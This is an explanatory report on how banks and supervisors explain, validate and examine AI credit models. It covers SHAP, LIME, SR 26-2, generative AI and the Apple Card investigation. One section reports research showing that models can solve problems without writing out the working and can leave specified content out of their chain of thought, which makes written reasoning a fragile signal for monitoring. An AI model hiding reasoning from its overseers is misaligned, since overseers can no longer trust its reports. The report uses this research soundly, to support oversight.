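If a bank uses a model that nobody can interpret, it can produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has run. SHAP, one of the two most common methods among UK financial firms, uses Shapley values. In game theory, these divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. For a credit model, the players are the inputs and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

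The calculation starts from the reference applicant, switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. Since the result depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the contribution φ of input *j*:

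φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out *j*, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The sum covers every possible S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. In Popoola and Sheppard's version, v(S) is the average score over other people's values for the remaining inputs, while the example here uses the reference applicant's values.

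With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

income: ½ × (0.62 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.54) = 0.19

postcode: ½ × (0.54 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.62) = 0.11

The contributions add up to 0.30, the full difference between 0.50 and 0.80, because the method gives each input half of the joint 0.14. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion groups, so software usually estimates the values instead of calculating them all.

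These numbers describe only the model, so 0.19 for income doesn't mean that low income causes default or that a pay rise would make this applicant more likely to repay. An illness, for example, might cause both the low income and the default.

They don't show whether the decision was fair, either. The 0.11 for postcode would be the same whether the postcode reflected local unemployment or stood in for race. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as such proxies (PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026)). A model that never receives an applicant's sex gives it a contribution of zero, yet may still put women at a disadvantage by penalising part-time work. Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model's decisions can pass every standard fairness test while its reasoning treats groups differently, and that post-hoc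 methods can't certify that it doesn't.

The explanation also depends on the choice of reference applicant. If the bank picks someone who lives in the refused applicant's postcode, the starting score is 0.54. Income then contributes 0.26 and postcode contributes nothing, although the model is the same.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original, and uses that formula as the explanation.

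The explanation can depend on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the risk score of anyone who earns less than $45,000, and the applicant earns $41,000. If her income is varied by up to $2,000 in the copies, it never reaches $45,000, and income appears not to matter. If it is varied by up to $10,000, it reaches $45,000 in some copies, and income may appear to be the main reason for her refusal.

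A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In the two-input example, replacing only the applicant's income with the reference income lowers her score to 0.54, and the bank would approve her. Replacing only her postcode gives a score of 0.62, and the bank would still refuse her. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this form may suit ordinary customers better than a technical account. For example, a bank could tell a customer that it would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

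To find the smallest change, the bank has to decide whether a $5,000 pay rise is a bigger change than two more years in the same job, and it can't work that out from the model. It also has to exclude advice the customer can't follow, such as to be ten years older. Even useful advice can go out of date. If the bank replaces its model while the customer is paying off her debts, she may follow the advice and be refused again.

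SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all work with query access to the model and some data on typical applicants. An examiner who has both could produce her own explanations and compare them with the bank's.

### Testing whether an explanation is right

A bank can check a predicted default against what the borrower did, but it has no record of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so a plausible explanation can still mislead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted measure of an explanation's correctness. They also list inaccuracy and instability among the limits of current methods, meaning that an explanation may misrepresent the decision or change drastically after a small change in the data.

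Researchers have been testing explanation tools on lending models for several years. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess evaluated commercial tools and found that no single one was best at every task.

Most tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. One of them, infidelity, treats the contributions as predictions of how far the score will fall when someone changes the inputs. It squares the errors and averages them, so lower is better. The table applies it to the Shapley values above and to a rival explanation that credits each input with the whole fall it would produce if it alone changed:

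| Inputs changed to reference values | Actual fall | Shapley prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Postcode | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

If the tester changes one input at a time, the rival explanation has no error and the Shapley values are off by 0.07 each time. If she also tests changing both inputs together, the Shapley values are more accurate overall, with an average squared error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0065 for the rival.

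Different tests can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, all established tests, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the score stays high. Comprehensiveness removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls.

Suppose a model starts everyone at a score of 0.10, then adds 0.50 for missed payments, high debt or both, and 0.20 for a short time in the job. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.80. One explanation for her score is her missed payments, and another is her short time in the job. The first does better on sufficiency, because missed payments alone would give her 0.60, while a short time in the job alone would give her 0.30. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing her short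 time in the job lowers her score to 0.60, while removing her missed payments leaves it at 0.80, since her high debt still adds 0.50.

A vendor could truthfully advertise either result. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation should determine the test, and they apply this to refusal notices. They examine a procedure proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors and names the factors with the largest Shapley contributions.

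In a hypothetical case, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when the applicant has both. The score is measured in log-odds, which can go above 1.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
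| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent enquiries, but fixing either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had misreported her use of credit limits, the notice would not prompt her to check.

Ranking factors by the last column wouldn't always work either. In the example with missed payments and high debt, improving either one alone changes nothing, so that ranking would leave out a penalty of 0.50. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, but they favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, whereas the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a much stronger applicant.

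Explanations can still be useful, but a bank's statement that it "uses SHAP" is weak evidence. A validator should ask which reference the bank used, which test the explanations passed, and whether the bank chose that test before seeing the results.

### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues made a non-binding proposal in a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the BIS that works with supervisors. They argue that under strict rules, the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation, because supervisors demand more of high-risk models and a lack of explainability can itself raise a model's risk rating.

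Some individual rules also fit AI models poorly. Banks' estimates of credit risk for capital purposes should be "plausible and intuitive", but two Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model's counterintuitive result may be the better estimate. Other rules set out what a bank must do when a model changes, but don't make clear what counts as a change in a model that updates itself as new data arrive. cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, concludes that applying the rules strictly would in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

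The BIS paper suggests that, as a first step, developers should have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of conditions. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would also need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, some of them done by outsiders, closer monitoring, human oversight, and a "circuit breaker" that automatically stops the model in extreme situations.

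These safeguards are better at catching sudden failures than constant ones. If a model has wrongly refused the same kind of applicant since its first day, its outputs are stable and the circuit breaker never trips. Human oversight could catch the problem, but an employee who can't follow the model has little basis for overruling it. Comparing outcomes between groups would be more likely to reveal it.

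The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, an area where Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has already used machine learning. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. Suppose the standard formula requires $100 million and the bank's model calculates $60 million. A 70% floor would require the bank to hold $70 million, and an 85% floor would require $85 million. The floor protects against a model whose estimate is far too low, even if nobody understands why, but it also removes most of the bank's incentive to build an accurate model.

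The cdbf.ch commentary urges caution about the condition that the gap in explainability must not be too great. There is no agreed unit for measuring that gap, so a bank and its supervisor could argue about it indefinitely. Better performance is also hard to prove, at least in lending, because the bank learns only whether the people it approved repay.

International guidance for insurance supervisors, also from 2025, leans more towards simple models. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak, it suggests that insurers consider a simpler model, or use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. A bank could similarly make decisions with a readable scorecard and have staff review the cases where a neural network gives a very different result. The bank would lose some accuracy, but it could still give every customer reasons from a model it understands.

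### Language models and their written reasoning

Shapley values work best with a fixed list of inputs and a single number as the output. A language model that summarises a loan file has neither. Its input is thousands of words, and even a 300-word letter contains about 10⁹⁰ possible groups of words. Removing the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so it doesn't produce a neutral reference. The output is text that can differ each time because the model generates each word partly at random, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, so an explanation of one summary might not fit the next.

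The bank can make the problem smaller by having the model produce a risk rating from 1 to 5 and by removing whole paragraphs instead of words. A file with eight paragraphs has 256 combinations of paragraphs to test. Running each one 20 times to average out the randomness takes 5,120 runs. This would show which paragraphs affected the rating, but not how the model interpreted them.

In its 2024 review, MAS found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs. Researchers have partly traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku turned particular prompts into answers. Such tracing requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have.

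Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion, though a bank may be tempted to treat it as evidence because it can read much like a credit officer's memo. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Irving, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) describes reading the chain of thought as a valuable but imperfect and fragile way to spot signs that a model intends to misbehave.

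A model's written reasoning has since become less dependable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning showed. By November, OpenAI researchers had found that some kinds of training can increase this control. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more capable.

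The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, published on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

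The tests show that a model can do a lot of work that never appears in its text, so a reviewer can't treat the text as complete. They don't show that a bank's language model gives false reasons, because they used mathematics problems rather than loan applications, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

Suppose a model rates an application as high-risk, and its written reasoning mentions only irregular income. A reviewer can't conclude from this that the applicant's surname played no part. To test that, she could run the file 50 times with the original surname and 50 times with another. If the model gives a high-risk rating 30 times with the original surname and 15 times with the other, the surname almost certainly affected the rating, even if all 100 explanations mention only irregular income. A US lender that copied that reason into a refusal notice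 could be breaking Regulation B, which requires the notice to state the factors that actually affected the decision.

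## Independent validation inside the bank

Fairness reports and explanations usually come from the people who built the model. Validators, who didn't build it, normally see the data and code as well as the reports, a level of access few outsiders get.

The best-known US guidance on validation is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main tests but sets lower expectations for banks, and it excludes generative AI.

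### Effective challenge

Both documents rely on effective challenge. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which contains the full text of SR 11-7, defines this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus grows with the number of loans has the wrong incentives. If she has never worked with a tree ensemble, she may miss its weaknesses. She also needs enough influence that the lending department can't ignore her findings.

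Under the 2011 guidance, what validators do matters more than their place on the organisation chart. Developers may run some of the tests themselves, provided that an independent person reviews the results and adds further tests. An examiner can look for cases in which validation changed a model. A team that has approved 200 models without asking for a change may have no influence, or the bank's developers may be exceptionally good.

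The staff who use a model also challenge it, but the guidance warns that their challenges tend to be one-sided. A lending department, for example, is more likely to complain about a model that refuses good customers than about one that approves too many people, especially in years when few borrowers default.

### Checking the design

Suppose a bank has built a 500-tree ensemble to predict whether an applicant for a personal loan will default within 12 months. The figures in this example are invented. The validator receives the training data (loans from 2021 to 2023), the code, the fitted model, the developers' test results and a document explaining the model's purpose and design. She reruns the code to see whether she gets the same model.

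She then assesses conceptual soundness, which means whether the design suits the job. She asks why the developers chose these inputs and whether the past borrowers in the training data resemble the people who will apply. She records that hardly any of those borrowers came through price-comparison websites, which now send the bank many of its applicants.

Next she tests sensitivity by changing one input slightly and watching the prediction. For a typical applicant, the predicted chance of default is 5% with an income of $44,000, 9% with $45,000 and 5% with $46,000. The jump occurs because the bank's system filled in $45,000 when people left the income box on the application form blank, and those applicants default more often. The model therefore treats anyone who really earns $45,000 as a bad risk.

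Comparing predictions with outcomes would not have revealed this. The model predicts 18 defaults among 200 past borrowers recorded at $45,000, and 18 occurred. Of those defaults, 16 were among the 150 borrowers who left the box blank and 2 were among the 50 who really earned that amount. The model is right on average but badly overstates the risk for those 50. The 2011 guidance also recommends changing several inputs at once, which can reveal interactions between them.

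The validator also fits an ordinary scorecard to the same data as a simpler model for comparison. She uses both models to rank 8,000 loans that the bank made in early 2025 by risk. Of the 1,000 loans the ensemble ranks riskiest, 158 defaulted, compared with 131 of the scorecard's riskiest 1,000. If each default costs $6,000, refusing the ensemble's 1,000 instead of the scorecard's would have saved about $162,000. The bank can weigh that saving against the cost of checking and explaining the ensemble, which nobody can read.

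Close agreement between the two models would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because both learned from data with hardly any website applicants and could both be wrong about that group. The OCC's 2011 text warns that a good match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its main form is back-testing, which uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Setting aside a random tenth of the 2021–2023 loans for testing is useful but cannot replace back-testing, because those borrowers lived through the same economy as the other borrowers.

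Suppose the model predicts a default rate of *p* for a group of *n* loans. If it is right, the number of defaults should fall in this range about 95% of the time:

np ± 1.96 × √(np(1 − p))

For the 8,000 loans from early 2025, the back-test gives these results:

| Risk group | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | Range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 63–97 | 84 |
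| Medium | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 127–173 | 161 |
| High | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 100–140 | 158 |

The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, but in a recession many default together, so the true range is wider. However, a recession would probably have raised defaults in all three groups, and only the high-risk group is outside its range. The validator splits that group by how the borrowers applied. The 400 who applied through websites had 88 defaults against a prediction of 48, while the other 600 had 70 against a prediction of 72, so the gap she noticed in the training data did affect the model's accuracy.

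This back-test covers only people the bank approved using its old scorecard. It also took a year, because the model predicts defaults over 12 months. For models that predict far ahead, the 2011 guidance suggests adding early warning measures, which for loans could include the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

### Refusing a model and recording why

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has fixed them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Here the validator requires the developers to treat a blank income field as its own category before launch. She approves the model for branch applicants but not for website applicants, whom the bank will keep scoring with the old scorecard.

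The validator's report should give each finding, the evidence for it, the developers' reply, the deadline and the person responsible. It should also record any decision by a senior manager to overrule the validator. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) asked for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. Documentation this detailed lets internal audit or an examiner repeat the back-test years later.

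### Monitoring after launch

A model can deteriorate without anyone changing it, because applicants and the economy change. Banks often measure this drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each risk group now with the share when the developers built the model:

index = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose the low, medium and high groups made up 50%, 35% and 15% of applicants then, and make up 40%, 35% and 25% now. The index is about 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.10 is stable, yet the high-risk share has grown by two-thirds. The validator should therefore look at the shares as well as the index. Both are available immediately, whereas defaults take months to appear.

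She should also study overrides, cases where staff overrule the model. Suppose loan officers lent to 200 people whom the model would have refused. The model predicted 28 defaults among them, but only 9 occurred. The officers evidently had information that the model lacked, perhaps because they had phoned the applicants' employers. According to the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that a model needs revision. Overrides also give the bank some repayment records for people the model would have refused, though the officers presumably picked the most promising ones.

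### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the full text of SR 26-2, is compatible with all these tests. It keeps effective challenge, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. The main changes are to which banks and models the guidance covers and how firmly it is worded.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
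|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the agencies supervised, according to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex ones; no simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative or agentic AI |
| Harm | Financial loss, poor decisions, damaged reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
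| Use before validation | Only with other controls, if validation isn't feasible | Also possible for urgent business needs, with controls |

The agencies said they drew on 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from industry and advances in modelling. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people had found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. Smaller banks complained that reviewing every model annually is a heavy burden for a bank with few specialists. SR 26-2 may still apply to a bank with less than $30 billion in assets if it relies heavily on complex models.

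Under the new guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. The guidance treats complexity separately, as part of the model's inherent risk. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. This lets validators spend more time on the models that matter most, but it also increases the harm from a wrong rating.

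The narrower description of harm in SR 26-2 leaves out some harm to applicants. The model that penalised people earning $45,000 would lead the bank to refuse some applicants a loan and lose a little profit. Under SR 26-2, the lost profit is model risk, but the harm to applicants counts only if it has financial consequences for the bank. Fair lending law may still protect those applicants if they belong to a group it covers.

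Like other US guidance, SR 26-2 is not binding. It says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says non-compliance "alone" will not. The difference is probably small, because a footnote in SR 26-2 still allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

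The agencies also withdrew several other documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's handbook on model risk, which covered AI. Orrick notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance. They can still use it as a manual.

### The exclusion of generative AI

The agencies said they left out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of machine learning, such as tree ensembles, remain covered.

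SR 26-2 says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Lending laws still apply, including the requirement to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

In April the agencies also promised a public request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, said the request would come "in the near future", but there was no sign of it in early December, nearly eight months later.

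In November the OCC (2026) instead published a framework to help its examiners assess AI, mainly generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework treats some principles of model risk management as useful for these systems. Banks may decide how often to test a system, and how independent the testers should be, based on the possible harm and how fast the system changes. But according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. It is still sensible for banks to read it to find out what examiners may ask.

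### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) made a different choice in its model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The principles are supervisory expectations rather than legal rules, and they apply to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include one with qualitative output, so the principles can cover a language model that summarises loan files. The PRA also expects banks to consider how interpretable a model is when they judge its complexity, and to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

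Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finalised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Unlike the American guidance, it has no size threshold. It is also guidance, and firms can scale their controls to the risk.

Neither document gives a detailed method for testing language models, and both leave much of that work to the bank. But neither gives a bank reason to exclude a model from the guidance because it is generative.

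### A model with no single job

Validation begins with a statement of what a model is for. A general-purpose model doesn't come with a useful statement of purpose, but the bank can write one for each use in its inventory, such as "summarise loan files for credit officers, who remain responsible for the decision". The OCC's framework similarly suggests that a bank could document what a system should and should not do, who may use it, what data it can reach and when a person must review its output.

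Undisclosed training data are harder to work around. The validator of the tree ensemble found that its training data included few website applicants, but she can't search a language model's training data for such gaps. She also can't be sure that a back-test is fair. If she gives the model companies' annual reports from 2022 and asks which companies later went bankrupt, it may do very well because its training data included news of the bankruptcies. She could use reports published after the model's training ended, or private loan files, but she would then have fewer cases.

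A changing model undermines monitoring because the bank has to retest each new version. The bank can rerun a fixed set of files, but comparing the total number of errors isn't enough. Suppose the old and new versions each make serious mistakes in 12 of 300 summaries, but only 3 of those files are the same. The error rate is unchanged, but the new version fails on 9 files that the old one handled correctly. Credit officers who have learned where the old version goes wrong will look in the wrong places.

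The deepest problem is the lack of a single outcome to judge a summary by. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but even repayment doesn't prove that the summary was good, because the summary may have left out something important. Staff therefore have to judge the summaries against the files, and their judgement is more open to dispute than a count of defaults.

Other parts of validation carry over better. Sensitivity tests work if the validator repeats each one often enough to separate a real effect from the model's randomness. She can also compare the model with a cheaper tool or with staff working unaided, and study credit officers' corrections as she would other overrides. Effective challenge needs the least change, because an independent person can refuse a use of the model whether it produces numbers or text.

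### Whether leaving it out was prudent

The agencies' caution has some merit. Detailed tests written in April 2026 might have been outdated by December because banks had replaced the models they were written for, and banks would have kept producing the paperwork. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the speed of change makes definitive guidance impractical but insists that banks must still face the risks. The FINOS blog post *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) called the exclusion "not a retreat" but an opening for consultation. That view was reasonable in May, but it has become weaker with each month that the request for information has not appeared.

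The exclusion also removed less than it may seem to, because SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative output. A model that writes summaries arguably fell outside it already, though one that rates applicants from 1 to 5 was covered. Despite the exclusion, supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

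Critics think banks need more than that. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general urged Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

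The case for a gap in the guidance is clearest when two models do the same job. If a large bank scores loan applicants with a tree ensemble, SR 26-2 describes how to validate it. If the bank switches to a language model that reads the application and gives a rating from 1 to 5, the guidance no longer applies, although the new model is more opaque and applicants face the same harm. A validator who wants to delay the launch then can't cite SR 26-2 to the head of lending and has to rely on the bank's own policy, which may not be strict enough.

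The rapid change in generative AI justifies leaving detailed tests out of the guidance, but not the basics. However quickly models change, a bank can define how it will use one, have someone independent test it for that use, give the tester the power to refuse approval, and record the result. SR 26-2 already sets out much the same steps for models from outside suppliers, even when the bank can't see the code or the data. Since the guidance is not binding, the agencies could have extended these basics to generative AI with little burden on banks, and added detailed tests later.

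## What supervisors can check for themselves

A validator is independent of a model's developers, but she still works for the bank. A supervisor who only reads her report has to trust that she ran the tests properly. Some supervisors have also analysed a lender's records themselves, ordered tests of a model, or inspected the data behind it.

### Asking insurers about their AI

In the United States, the states supervise insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has drafted a questionnaire called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. In the first part, insurers report how widely they use AI. A regulator who wants more detail can then ask about governance, high-risk systems and data. According to Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, the questions mainly concern harm to consumers, such as inaccuracy and discrimination,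 but also cover danger to the insurer's finances.

Twelve states piloted the tool from March to September 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Regulators don't have to use it, and February minutes (NAIC, 2026) record that its governance questions are not meant to create new requirements. But an insurer can hardly ignore questions from its home state. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised insurers to treat a request as if it were an early examination, since their answers might influence what examiners look at later.

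The answers on the form are the insurer's own account. Suppose an insurer rates a claims model as low-risk because an employee makes the final decision. The regulator can't tell from the form whether employees ever overrule the model. She could find out by requesting 200 claim files and counting how often they did. The NAIC (2026) reports that some states used the tool in examinations of how insurers treat customers, and others used it in more general inquiries. Regulators routinely request files in these examinations, but in a general inquiry they may not ask for anything beyond the form.

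The pilot tested the questionnaire rather than any insurer's model. The NAIC kept the scope broad so that it could narrow the questions later, and planned to release a revised version for comment in September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted by Law Week Colorado, thought regulators mostly wanted "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". The questionnaire suits that purpose, but completed forms are weak evidence that a model treats customers fairly.

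### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs made the card's lending decisions through a bank chartered in New York. The state's financial supervisor, the New York State Department of Financial Services, investigated and published its findings in the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

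The Department's examiners analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch that August until the first complaints. They used regression, which estimates how much one characteristic matters when others are equal. A simple version looks like this:

credit limit = a + b × (is a woman) + c × (credit score) + d × (income) + …

Here *b* is the remaining difference between women and men with the same credit score, income and so on. The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair lending law.

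The Department did not publish the variables or the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining difference was zero or just small. There were so many applicants that, if half were women and the bank approved about half of everyone, a difference in approval rates of more than about 0.3 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Readers also don't know how large a gap the Department would have considered a violation.

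The choice of variables also determines what a regression can show. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the gap disappears when an examiner compares only people with equally long credit histories. The bank appears to treat similar applicants alike. But it may give credit history more weight than it needs to, which this regression can't detect. Upstart's monitor left credit histories out of its gap measurements for much the same reason. The Department acknowledged that lawful factors such as credit history can carry past discrimination into present decisions.

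The Department relied more on the bank when it looked at individual complaints. The bank named the factors behind each decision, such as income or missed payments, and the Department found that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy. The report doesn't mention examiners running applications through the model themselves. It also doesn't explain how they determined applicants' sex, which card issuers usually don't record.

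Even so, the investigation settled more than the argument on Twitter could. The Department found that spouses often had different credit records, since only one of them might be named on the mortgage, for example. Many couples had believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. The Department also criticised the bank's customer service, including a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their credit limit. The bank had dropped the rule soon after the complaints.

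### Explaining a model from its records

Examiners who have records of a model's decisions but cannot query it can still learn something about why it made them. SHAP, the explanation method based on Shapley values, typically needs 500 extra queries for each decision it explains. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu et al., 2026) proposes a method that needs only past inputs and decisions. It fits a formula that predicts the model's decisions by adding up a contribution from each input. During fitting, the software repeatedly hides some inputs at random so that the formula can make a rough prediction from the rest. The most important input is the one whose value changes the prediction most.

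The usual alternative is to train a copy of the model on the records and explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation can change with the type of copy, which would give a bank grounds to dispute it. Their own method avoids this problem, but it can make an input appear important when the model doesn't use it. If a model uses only income, and part-time workers earn less, part-time work may still appear important because it helps predict the decisions. An examiner could use the method to decide what to ask the bank about, but she would need to query the model to establish what caused its decisions.

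The method also works with language models. The researchers used it to explain how one of OpenAI's smaller models screened CVs, without sending the model any extra requests. A supervisor could do the same with a language model's ratings of loan files, provided the bank had kept both the files and the ratings.

### Who chooses the sample

An examiner's analysis can be no better than the records the bank hands over. For example, a hypothetical lender with 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants might refuse some applications for lack of documents, label them "incomplete", and leave them out of the file it gives the examiner.

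| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 | |
| Approved | 3,000 | 2,500 | |
| True approval rate | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Left out as "incomplete" | 100 | 700 | |
| Approval rate in the file | 61% | 58% | 0.95 |

An examiner can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, even if nobody at the lender intended to deceive. For example, staff may ask part-time workers for more documents, and more of the women may work part-time.

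A supervisor can find out whether applications are missing from the lending department's file by taking 50 application numbers at random from the system that receives applications and looking for them in the file. If 8% of applications are missing, she has about a 98% chance of finding at least one gap. The check works only if she draws the numbers from the system herself, because any numbers the lending department picks from its own file will be there.

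An examiner who queries the model also needs to check that she is testing the version the bank uses. She can resubmit some past applications and compare the scores with those the bank recorded at the time. If they differ, either she has a different version or the records are wrong.

### Groups hidden inside an average

A complete sample can still mislead an examiner who compares only large groups. In this invented example, each combination of age and sex has 500 applicants:

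| Approval rate | Under 40 | 40 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Women | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 1.00 overall, but 0.67 among applicants under 40. The lender may be treating young women as likely to stop work and have children, while older women's high approval rate offsets the effect in the overall figure. An examiner needs individual records to find this, because a table of approval rates by sex would show no difference.

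A supervisor can't simply test every possible subgroup and report whatever she finds. If she makes 100 comparisons and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, she should expect about five false alarms even if the lender treats everyone alike. A sensible remedy is to check each alarm against another quarter's records.

Subgroups can also differ in how well anyone can explain their results. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, studied a model that starts with a readable scorecard and adds a correction from machine learning. They measured how much of each prediction came from the scorecard:

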